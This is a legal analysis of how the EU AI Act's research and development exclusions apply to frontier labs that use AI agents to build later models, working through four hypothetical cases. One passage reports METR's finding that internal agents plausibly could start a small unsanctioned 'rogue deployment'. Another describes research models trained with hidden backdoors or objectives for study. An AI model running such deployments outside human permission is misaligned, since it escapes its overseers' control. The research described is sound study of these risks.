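# The EU AI Act's research and development exclusions and AI-driven research inside AI laboratories

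## The AI Act's basic terms and how laboratories use AI to build AI

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It does not apply to AI made solely for scientific research, nor to the research, testing and development that comes before an AI product's release or first use. The leading AI companies now continuously use AI agents to help build their next models, which raises the questions of how much of that work falls outside the Act and whether it can stay outside permanently.

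The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls the Act's coverage of companies' internal use of their own AI an open question, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Much depends on a few terms whose legal definitions differ from their everyday meanings.

### A product-safety law

The Act is the same kind of law as the EU's rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under such rules, a manufacturer can build and scrap prototypes in its workshop, and its duties begin when the product goes out to customers. Article 2(1) of the Act follows this pattern. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, the Act applies first of all to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market or put AI systems into service in the Union. It covers a company in California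 on the same terms as one in Paris, because coverage depends on where the product is marketed or put into service.

The legal event starts the duties, but many of them concern work done earlier. For example, the Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, so its provider must have risk management, logging and human oversight in place before the software goes on sale, as the European Commission, the Union's executive, explains in its questions and answers on the Act. If the provider never sells the software or puts it to use, those duties never apply. There are exceptions to this pattern, because Article 2(1) also covers organisations in the Union that only use AI systems, and companies abroad when somebody uses their system's output in the Union.

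An AI system can fall within the Act without its provider owing anything under it. The Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems that need only some transparency (a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know it is a chatbot), and the rest, whose providers have no duties specific to that level. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that about 85% of systems would carry no requirements. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties, the heaviest of which apply to providers of the most capable models.

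### Models, systems and who answers for them

An AI model is the trained component, in practice a large file of numbers and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with whatever lets somebody use it. The Commission, citing the Act's recital 97, gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. In a chat application, for example, the network that predicts the next word is the model, and the whole application is the system. The legal definition of a system is broad and covers any "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

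The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out actions such as running a program as well as answering questions. The European Commission's view, which it describes as preliminary, is that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. A research agent, which a laboratory runs internally to write code and carry out experiments, is therefore a system built on a model, and the rules for both systems and models can apply to it.

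Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that drafts letters, translates contracts and repairs computer code qualifies, but one that can only find tumours on scans does not. Models at least as capable as the most advanced ones can carry what the Act calls systemic risk, in which case their providers have extra duties. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which matters for models that a laboratory keeps to itself.

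The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The firm that sells the job-application software under its brand is a provider, and would be one even if it gave the software away. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The supermarket chain that screens applicants with that software is a deployer. One company can hold both roles. AI companies use the term "internal deployment" for any in-house use of their own models, and Pistillo points out that this usage is generally broader than the Act's notion of a deployer.

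Placing on the market is one of two events that trigger most duties under the Act. It means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. If a company opens subscriptions to its translation model to customers in Madrid, it places the model on the market on the day it first does so, and later subscriptions do not place it on the market again.

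Putting an AI system into service means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. No sale is needed, so a hospital that writes its own program for ranking emergency patients and starts using it in its emergency ward has put the program into service. It is disputed whether a laboratory does the same when its engineers start using a research agent.

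In the wording that Eduverse reproduces, both AI systems and general-purpose models can be placed on the market, but only systems can be put into service. A system such as a hospital program can therefore come under the Act in either way, while a model on its own can come under it only by being placed on the market. A laboratory that never offers its model to anyone outside can at least argue that the model was never placed on the market and so falls outside the Act.

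### What recitals and guidelines can do

Only the articles and annexes of an EU regulation lay down binding rules. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the legislature's reasons. Holistic AI's *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a private reference site, states the usual position that a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. If an article can be read in two ways, a recital can help decide between them, but it cannot create an exception that the articles lack or cancel one that they contain. This limit matters here because Pistillo's reading of the research exclusions draws on seven recitals as well as on the articles.

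The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes its guidelines on prohibited practices as legal explanations and practical examples that help people understand and comply. Such guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. They still matter in practice because the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and its guidelines on those models show how it intends to interpret the law. A laboratory does not break the law merely by interpreting it differently, but it should expect to have to defend its interpretation. Answers on a Commission help page carry even less authority than guidelines, which matters for anyone relying on the Commission's remarks about agents.

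### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages. Its definitions and first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, although those whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so no supervisor could punish a breach of these duties during their first year.

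The European Union amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It changed 36 articles and added six, by the count in Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, so older accounts of the Act often give outdated dates.

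The amendment left both research exclusions unchanged. Pistillo's quotations of them from May 2026, before the amendment, match the current text. The legislature narrowed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions for small and mid-sized companies, but neither change affects the argument about research. Legal commentary from before July 2026 therefore remains usable on the exclusions, even where its timetable is out of date.

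### How laboratories use AI to build AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

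Those are hours of running time, which is a poor guide to finished work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Most of the growth was in code, technical help and monitoring training runs, while people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and thinks research as a whole is probably speeding up less than they suggest.

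Later that month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a different kind of figure, from its R&D Automation Index. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found none of the measured work at AL5.

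The rise is steep, but the figure is uncertain because Anthropic graded its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Reports also differ on the starting point. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, gives it as 1% in March. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Epoch presents the list as a first attempt, drawn from existing literature and brainstorming, and has asked for corrections. OpenAI used the same list to sort what its agents spend their output on, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared. The share of work led by AI also does not measure the speed of research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the slowest remaining task, still done by humans, limits the overall pace.

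Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder notes in its coverage that human review of this code has become the new bottleneck. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. It concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the survey's framing and METR's own earlier finding that people answer such questions with poor calibration. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automates research fully. A statement that no work is fully autonomous is therefore weak reassurance.

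Evidence from outside the laboratories is scarcer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents did significant engineering work inside the companies and could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were markedly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

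METR also judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. Any company could have left the exercise silently and could redact what it had disclosed, so the report is better evidence than a company's own account but not a full audit. The finding matters for the Act because such a risk can arise inside the laboratory before any customer has seen the model.

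Laboratories use their models before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, Pistillo notes, and Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use as common among frontier companies. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

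There is also no obvious day on which the research ends. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Even a safety restriction at OpenAI redirected much of the work instead of stopping it. In August the company required staff to run Astra, its most sensitive model, only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the drop. The Act's product-safety logic assumes a development phase followed by a market phase, but in these laboratories the development of one model overlaps with the previous model's time on the market.

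### The two exclusions and four cases

Article 2(6), the scientific-research exclusion, exempts from the Act any AI system or AI model, and its output, that somebody has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as the "sole purpose".

Article 2(8), the development exclusion, exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act if it takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Under the text that Eduverse reproduces, such activities must still comply with other applicable EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

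Four cases test these words. In each, a laboratory does AI research with AI or on AI, and in three of them research agents help build a later model, called the successor.

In Case A, the simplest commercial situation, the laboratory already sells a general-purpose model in the Union and runs its research agents on that same model. Anthropic's practice is close to this. Pistillo quotes a publication on Anthropic's research blog in which the company describes using existing Claude models to help develop future generations.

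In Case B, the laboratory has a new general-purpose model that no customer can use yet. It runs research agents on the model for five months, then releases the model in the Union. Five months is within the range of known practice, from at least six weeks for Mythos Preview to six months for GPT-4.

Case C starts the same way, but the laboratory never releases the model. It keeps the model permanently as an in-house researcher and sells only the successors that the model helps to build. Pistillo counts permanent internal use as a form of internal deployment. During the first five months, an outside observer could not tell Case C from Case B, and the laboratory itself may not have decided yet whether to release the model.

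Case D is much smaller. Researchers train a modest model for a single interpretability experiment, which studies how a model works internally, and publish the findings. No customer ever uses the model, and neither does anyone building a commercial one.

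## The exclusion for AI made solely for scientific research

The scientific-research exclusion in Article 2(6) can last longer than the development exclusion in Article 2(8), which ends when a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. AI that qualifies under Article 2(6) stays outside the whole Act, including its bans, for as long as scientific research remains its only purpose. A laboratory that wanted to keep its research agents outside the Act permanently would therefore look to this exclusion first. Whether its agents qualified would depend largely on terms the Act does not define.

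### The wording, phrase by phrase

The exclusion applies to AI systems or models "specifically developed" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo takes this to mean AI built only for that use. On that reading, a network that astronomers train to classify galaxies would qualify, but a commercial chatbot they use for the same task would not, because its maker built it for general use. University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, a guide for the university's own researchers, likewise says that both development and use must serve only scientific research, so the exclusion does not cover tools already on the market.

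The words "and put into service" add a condition about use and also limit what the exclusion protects. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market. They think the exclusion covers AI that researchers use in-house or supply directly to a collaborator, but may not cover a model that researchers upload to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, even if the download is free. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whom Pistillo cites, similarly argue that a public release probably no longer has scientific research as its sole purpose.

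The phrase "put into service" is hard to apply to models. The Act defines putting into service only for systems, yet Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both apply the phrase to "AI systems or AI models". If the definition applied strictly, no model could meet the condition on its own, and the mention of models in Article 2(6) would have no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, so putting a model into service probably means starting to use it, most likely inside a system.

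The "sole purpose" requirement rules out mixed uses. If a company's in-house model runs experiments and also reviews contracts for the legal department, it has two purposes and does not qualify. Wernick and Meding hold that a system is also disqualified if it *may* be used for product-oriented research. On that reading, almost no capable general-purpose model would qualify, whatever its owner intended. But Article 2(6) refers to the AI's purpose, which is narrower than everything the AI could do. A laboratory could in principle train a model with very broad abilities and intend it only for science. The article also does not limit the exclusion to universities or non-profit bodies, so a company can rely on it too.

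Most of the dispute concerns the phrase "scientific research and development". "Development" ordinarily includes turning knowledge into something usable, which suggests that the legislature had more than pure science in mind. Pistillo also raises an opposite possibility in a footnote, that the phrase may refer to scientific projects more generally and not to AI research. In that case, a biologist's protein model could qualify, while a laboratory studying its own language models would have to rely on Article 2(8). However, the wording does not separate computer science from the other sciences, and Pistillo does not base his argument on this possibility.

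Finally, the exclusion covers AI systems and models "including their output". Article 2(1) applies the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, so without these words, a California lab's research system could come under the Act if a colleague in Paris used its results.

A laboratory would have a weak argument if it claimed that a successor model is the "output" of the research agents that helped to build it. The agents' output is code and experimental results, whereas the successor comes from running that code on data and chips. The successor is also an AI model in its own right, so it would have to pass the test of Article 2(6) itself, and a model that the laboratory trains to sell cannot pass.

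### How the exclusion entered the Act

The early drafts of the Act contained no research exemptions. Wernick and Meding report that critics objected to the omission and that the legislature added the exemptions during the negotiations. They also report that nobody reviewed the Act's likely effect on academic research, and attribute some of the present difficulties to this lack of attention.

A research exemption was under discussion by September 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) announced a seminar on it by Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, based on a paper due to appear in the *Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions*. In the paper's subtitle, Colonna asks whether the exemption is "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to avoid rules by arranging an activity so that they do not apply.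 She argued that the proposal did not acknowledge how research had changed, with many disciplines and many public and private organisations now working on the same project.

Her criticism also applies to the final text. If a university and a company build a model together, the university may want only to publish findings while the company hopes for a product. Article 2(6) does not specify whose purpose counts. The same mix of purposes occurs inside a single AI laboratory, where safety researchers and product engineers may use the same agents.

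### The narrow reading

The case for a narrow exclusion starts from recital 25, which AI Act Explorer reproduces in its 2024 wording. The recital justifies excluding AI made solely for scientific research by the aims of supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science. A separate sentence covers "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", which is also excluded, but only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

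Pistillo infers from the separate treatment that the two kinds of research are different. If so, research aimed at a product is not "scientific research and development" under Article 2(6), however rigorous its methods. The exclusion would then cover only AI that a developer builds and uses for research that is not aimed at a product. Kostov (2026), writing about research exemptions and scientific freedom, finds the same distinction in the words "sole purpose".

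This reading fits the structure of the Act. If all product research counted as scientific, a company could describe its own development tools as scientific and keep them outside the Act indefinitely. That would be hard to reconcile with a recital that exempts product-oriented work only temporarily.

The recital's wording does not compel this conclusion, however, because it does not expressly rule out research that is both scientific and product-oriented. It also uses "scientific research and development activity" for work on AI before release, which suggests that the drafters did not reserve "scientific" for work unconnected with any product. Pistillo's inference is reasonable, but a court could reject it without contradicting any article of the Act.

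### The comparison with chemicals law

Because the Act defines neither kind of research, Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH distinguishes "scientific research and development" from "product and process orientated research and development" and exempts the scientific kind from some of its obligations and restrictions. It also gives product research a time-limited exemption.

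Under REACH, scientific research is experimentation, analysis or research carried out under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes this as laboratory-scale work, including routine quality control and diagnostic tests. Conditions are controlled if the researchers have measures to minimise or control people's exposure and the risks to people and the environment. For example, they might restrict handling of the substance to qualified staff and collect the waste.

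Product research is "any scientific development related to product development or the further development of a substance". The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant, improving a process in full production and investigating possible uses for a substance. Pistillo concludes that REACH separates the two kinds of research by scale and by purpose, without giving priority to either.

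He then applies both criteria to AI. His main examples of scientific research are "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it in a contained setting. In one experiment, researchers trained models with hidden backdoors, so that they misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared, and then tested whether safety training removed the behaviour. In another, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and used it for practice audits.

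Pistillo also counts interpretability research as scientific. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with a now largely outdated architecture, similar to GPT-2's, and forced most of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero. This made the models' internal computations easier to separate from one another. An example from outside AI research is a model that Google DeepMind developed with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

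He classifies reinforcement-learning pipelines that patch weaknesses in current AI systems as product-oriented research, along with ways of making better use of graphics processors. In general, he treats research as product-oriented if it serves to improve or scale up AI capabilities, AI products or the training process. Much of what research agents now do, such as writing code and monitoring training runs, would count as product-oriented to the extent that it serves the next commercial model.

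Scale is the weaker of the two criteria, because purely scientific projects can be very large. Pistillo himself raises the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One of its research collaborations announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in a paper signed by about 3,000 people, yet nobody would call the project product development. The Human Brain Project, a very large European neuroscience programme, is another example. A limit on computation could be useful for other reasons, but it would not separate science from product research, because a company can test a product idea on a very small model.

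This objection is weaker against the requirement of controlled conditions, because even an enormous experiment can be contained. Pistillo suggests that chemicals law may regulate scientific research more lightly because containment limits the harm if something goes wrong. A deliberately flawed model on an isolated computer is well contained, but an agent that can change a company's own code and start training runs is much less so, even if its task is purely scientific. However, Article 2(6) does not mention containment, so a court would have to take the condition from chemicals law.

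Purpose is closer to the wording of Article 2(6), but it can be hard to establish. Pistillo gives the example of a company whose AI system devises and tests a new learning method, which the company then uses as the basis for its future models. When the work began, it might have been impossible to tell whether it would lead to a publication, a product or both. Interpretability research raises the same problem, because a method for understanding a model's internal workings could later help engineers correct faults in a commercial model.

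Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, describe research and commerce as a spectrum and ask whether a model built only for research loses its exemption retroactively if it later proves commercially valuable. The wording of Article 2(6) partly answers this. The exemption depends on the purpose for which the AI was developed and put into service, so a later change of plan need not alter the status of the earlier research. If the laboratory sells the model, the Act could apply from then on. If it sells only a later product that draws on the findings, the research model's purpose may never have changed. However, this answer depends on an honest account of the original purpose, and the laboratory holds most of the evidence.

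Another weakness of the comparison with REACH is that REACH defines product research as a kind of "scientific development", so chemicals law treats both kinds of research as scientific. Its definitions support distinguishing research by purpose, but not the claim that product-oriented research is unscientific. Pistillo presents REACH only as an initial point of reference and leaves open how far its definitions should guide the reading of the AI Act.

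### The broad reading

A laboratory that wanted a wider exclusion could point instead to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research, including "technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research and privately funded research". If "scientific research" had the same meaning in the AI Act, it could cover a company's work on better training methods even though the company paid for the work and hoped to profit from it.

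The EU treaties also support this approach, since they give the Union the objective of strengthening its scientific and technological bases and making its industry more competitive. Wernick and Meding note that research units at companies such as Google and Meta do work similar to that of universities, and that some commentators accept that a unit such as Google Health could qualify for the scientific-research exclusion in certain circumstances. They warn, however, against weakening companies' obligations by interpreting either research exclusion too generously.

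Recent guidance makes the data-protection comparison less favourable to AI laboratories than recital 159 suggests. According to Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, now uses six factors to identify genuine scientific research:

- a methodical and systematic approach
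- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- verifiable results that are open to scrutiny, normally through peer review
- researchers who can make scientific choices independently
- the aim of contributing to society's general knowledge and wellbeing
- a potential contribution to scientific knowledge, or a new application of it

Research that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific. If one is missing, the organisation must justify why its work still qualifies. A commercial interest does not disqualify the research, and the Board accepts legitimate limits on publication to protect trade secrets.

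A laboratory's secret work on its next model would probably satisfy the factors about method and novelty. It would have more trouble with outside scrutiny and contribution to general knowledge, because the laboratory's advantage depends on keeping the results to itself. A research unit that regularly published its methods would have a much better claim to the exclusion, even inside a commercial company.

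There is also reason to be cautious about borrowing a definition from data-protection law, because a generous definition gives up much more protection under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to scientific research and only relaxes some of its rules, such as those on how long an organisation may keep data, in return for safeguards. Article 2(6) excludes AI made solely for scientific research from the AI Act altogether.

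Legal scholars disagree more about how to resolve the ambiguity than about whether it exists. Michèle Finck examined the exemptions in a 2025 article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, which Pistillo cites for its comparison with the GDPR. In her summary in the University of Tübingen's *New Publication on the AI Act's Research Exemption*, Finck calls the exemptions ambiguous and difficult to apply, and doubts that they give researchers the safe space the legislature intended. Kostov notes that even a complete exclusion can protect scientific freedom too little if it covers only a narrow class of research. These arguments for a wider exclusion mainly concern scientists who face uncertain burdens, but an exclusion wide enough to reassure a university might also cover a company's secret development work.

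Finck and others have asked for clearer guidance. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's planned guidance and says stakeholders want to know how Article 2(6) and (8) apply in practice, particularly to pre-clinical research and product development. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on this point.

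### Recital 109 and general-purpose models

Recital 109, which concerns the duties of general-purpose model providers, seems to give researchers a broader exemption than Article 2(6) does. It removes the need to comply for "persons who develop or use models for" scientific research purposes, among others. Article 2(6) requires both development and use for science, whereas the recital uses "or" and omits the words "specifically" and "sole". Read literally, the recital would let a person take a model that somebody built for sale and use it for research without having to comply with those duties.

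Pistillo rejects this interpretation because a recital cannot override an article, and he cites Court of Justice judgments from 1998 to 2026 to that effect. Recital 109 therefore cannot change the "and" in Article 2(6) to "or".

The two provisions can also be partly reconciled. The duties that recital 109 refers to belong to providers, and a scientist who merely uses another company's model is normally not its provider. For such users, the recital may only confirm what already follows from the Act's definitions. It does not help a laboratory that sells a model and also uses it for research, because the sale makes the laboratory a provider.

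A different problem arises when researchers put a general-purpose model inside a system they build only for science. Suppose a laboratory takes a model from its commercial range and adds a laboratory notebook, experiment software and instructions that restrict it to studying neural networks. Only the surrounding system was built specifically for research. Pistillo observes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", which may mean that each must pass the test separately. The research system could then be outside the Act while the model inside it remained covered.

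Pistillo leaves the question open and notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. Separate treatment would prevent a company from avoiding its duties for a commercial model by placing it in a research tool. The drawback is that the exclusion would depend partly on how a developer divides its software. Two laboratories could use the same model for the same experiments, one through a purpose-built system and the other through its ordinary coding assistant, and only the first could claim the exclusion for its system.

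Treating a research agent's system separately would not qualify it for the exclusion if the agent's task is product development. The system might exist only for research, but on the narrow reading that work would not count as scientific research.

### The four cases

AI that fails the test in Article 2(6) may still fall outside the Act. The laboratory may rely on the development exclusion or argue that its AI was never put into service or placed on the market.

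In **Case A**, the model that the laboratory already sells does not qualify for the exclusion under either reading, because the laboratory developed it for customers as well as for itself. The agents that run on it do not qualify under the narrow reading, because they help build a commercial successor. Under the broad reading, the laboratory could claim the exclusion for the agent system alone, if it built the system only for research and if systems and models are judged separately. It would still have its duties as provider of the model.

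**Case B.** Research agents run on the new model for five months before its release. If the laboratory planned the release from the start, research was never the model's sole purpose, so the exclusion does not cover it even if applied commercial research counts as scientific. A purpose-built agent system could again qualify on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one. The absence of customers during those five months is irrelevant here because the test concerns the reasons for developing and using the model.

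The choice of reading matters most in **Case C**. The laboratory never sells the model and may have trained it only to do research. On the narrow reading, the model still does not qualify for the exclusion, because the research leads to successors that the laboratory sells. On the broad reading, a court that relied only on recital 159 of the GDPR could treat the work as applied, privately funded research and exclude both the model and the agents from the Act. If the court also used the Data Protection Board's factors, the laboratory would have to explain why secret work on its own products should count as scientific research.

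The facts could also defeat the claim. The laboratory would struggle to show that research was the model's sole purpose if it had not yet decided, when training the model, whether to release it, or if its legal or personnel department routinely used the model. Whether or not the claim succeeds, the successors remain subject to the Act's ordinary rules.

**Case D.** The small model qualifies on both readings, because its makers trained it for one interpretability experiment, use it for nothing else and publish what they learn. It would fail to qualify only on the minority view that Article 2(6) does not cover AI research. Publishing the findings does not put the exclusion at risk, but uploading the model might, for the reasons Wernick and Meding give. If a commercial research agent ran the experiment, the agent would not be excluded along with the model, because recital 25 keeps other AI systems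 used for research within the Act.

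## The exclusion for research and development before release or first use

Unlike Article 2(6), the development exclusion in Article 2(8) has no test of purpose, so a company can rely on it while working openly towards a product. However, the exclusion lasts only until release or first use.

The two provisions also exclude different things. Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model, whereas Article 2(8) excludes work done before release or first use. If a company spends a year building software that reads X-rays, the Act does not apply to that year's work, but it applies to the software once a hospital starts using it on patients, as it would to any other medical software.

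Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) is therefore hardly an exception, since it covers a period before most of the Act's duties begin anyway. It still has some effect, because the Act also covers organisations that only use AI systems. Without the exclusion, a company in the EU might count as a deployer as soon as its engineers tried out an unfinished system.

### What the wording covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which the exclusion covers "any" research, testing or development activity. It therefore does not matter whether the work is scientific or commercial, or whether a university or a company does it. Wernick and Meding think the exclusion protects commercial providers' internal research and leaves them fairly free to experiment, as long as the product complies when they bring it to market. They add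 that providers have to start planning for compliance during development.

Other EU law, such as the rules on personal data, still applies to excluded work. Under Recital 25, researchers should also follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research".

The exclusion covers activity "regarding" particular AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and "their" refers to those same systems or models. The exclusion therefore applies to each system or model separately, and ends when that one is placed on the market or put into service, whichever comes first. A company that released one model in March can still rely on the exclusion in April for work on its next model, but not for further tests of the March model.

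In 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Recital 13 of the amendment says that a defence under national law can cover legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A company that tests a system already on sale may need that defence, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies once a system is on sale.

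Article 2(8) does not settle what happens when a company updates a released model. If the update counts as a new model, its development is excluded until the company releases it. If it is still the same model, the excluded period ended with the first release. Wernick and Meding worry that researchers who publish a system partway through a project could bring the whole project under the Act too early. Treating each model separately reduces that risk, because publishing an early saved copy would end the excluded period for that copy, but not necessarily for a substantially different model that the project produces later.

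The European Commission discussed the exclusion in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises the exclusion as covering research, development and testing before release, but not real-world testing, and adds "i.e. during the training stage". That phrase is narrower than Article 2(8), which also covers tests of a model whose training has finished. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission emphasises a narrow interpretation of the exclusions from the Act, so it would probably resist attempts to read Article 2(8) broadly.

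### The stages of building a model

Pistillo divides the work before deployment into planning, pre-training and post-training, and considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of these or only some. Evaluation takes place during and after these stages. Most of this work seems safely excluded, and the doubts are mainly about borderline cases.

Pre-training, in which a laboratory trains a base model on a very large body of data, is the clearest case of activity the exclusion covers. Training produces the model, so an exclusion for developing models would exclude very little if it left training out. One could object that Article 2(8) does not mention training, whereas Article 57, on supervised test programmes, lists "development, training, testing and validation" as separate activities.

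The exclusion covers planning a particular model, which includes choosing its architecture, training method and data, often with the help of small trial models. The wording fits less well when researchers study a general question, such as why neural networks memorise some examples, without a particular model in mind. This makes little difference, because the Act's duties concern identifiable systems and models, and a purely theoretical study involves neither.

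Post-training, which improves the base model through fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning and safety training, is also development. The dispute arises because laboratories start using models before they finish them. Pistillo notes that internal use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots broadened during late-stage training, and that Anthropic made substantial use of versions of Opus 4.7 before releasing it. In such cases, the model is still in development, but a system built on one of its snapshots may already be in service, depending on when trial use becomes service. The exclusion could then have ended for the system while still applying to the model.

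The word "testing" covers evaluation. The Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently before it reaches the market or goes into service, which confirms that such tests belong to the excluded period. A laboratory can therefore run benchmarks, or let a model act freely on a simulated computer network, without having to comply with the Act. Under the article, only tests in real-world conditions fall outside the exclusion.

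### The AI being built and the AI that helps to build it

When research agents help to build a successor model, the successor is the object of the research and the agents are its instruments. Article 2(8) excludes activity regarding the successor, but that does not necessarily mean it excludes the agents too. Similarly, a lift manufacturer's prototypes need not meet the safety rules for lifts, but the crane in its workshop still has to meet the rules for cranes.

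Recital 25 supports this distinction. If a provider markets an AI system or puts it into service "as a result of such research and development activity", that system must comply with the Act. Apart from AI made solely for scientific research, "any other AI system" used to conduct research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". The recital's only exception for research tools is therefore the one in Article 2(6). Pistillo reaches the same conclusion from the article itself, which in his view does not concern the use of AI to produce research results.

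Because of the word "remain", the recital does not itself bring a research agent under the Act. It only prevents a laboratory from claiming that an agent is exempt because it is used for research. An agent that is still in development can be outside the Act because it is itself the object of research.

The same agent can therefore be an object of research at first and an instrument of research later. Suppose engineers give a new agent fifty old programming problems whose answers they already know. The exclusion covers this because they are testing the agent. They then ask it to repair the software for its successor's next training run. If the trial is over and the agent has been put into service, Article 2(8) no longer excludes it from the Act, even though the successor is months from release.

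The recital's sentence about tools mentions AI systems but not models. However, the definition of a general-purpose AI model contains an exception for models "used for research". Unlike the wording of Article 2(8), that phrase fits a model used as a research tool. The exception may help a laboratory argue that the unreleased model inside a research agent is outside the rules for general-purpose models. It does not exempt the agent, which is a system.

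### Is the agents' work itself development?

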